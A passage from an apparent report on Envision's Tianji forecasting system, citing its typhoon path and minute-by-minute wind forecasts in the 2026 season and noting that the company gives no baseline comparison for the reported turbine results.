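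Envision's most concrete evidence of Tianji's use in the field comes from the 2026 typhoon season. According to the October article on 中金在线 about the wind energy fair, Tianji predicted the paths of three typhoons 72 hours ahead, then forecast the wind minute by minute as they passed. During Typhoon Saudel, 225 Envision turbines at nine wind farms in Zhejiang and Fujian withstood winds of up to 44.65 metres per second, and all were running again within an hour after the storm passed. During Typhoon Dolphin, wind farms in the Cangnan area ran at full output for up to 23.13 hours in one day because Envision did not shut down every site as a precaution. These results are useful to the owners, but the turbines' own strength explains part of them, and Envision doesn't say how much power the same wind farms would have produced with another company's three-day forecast.
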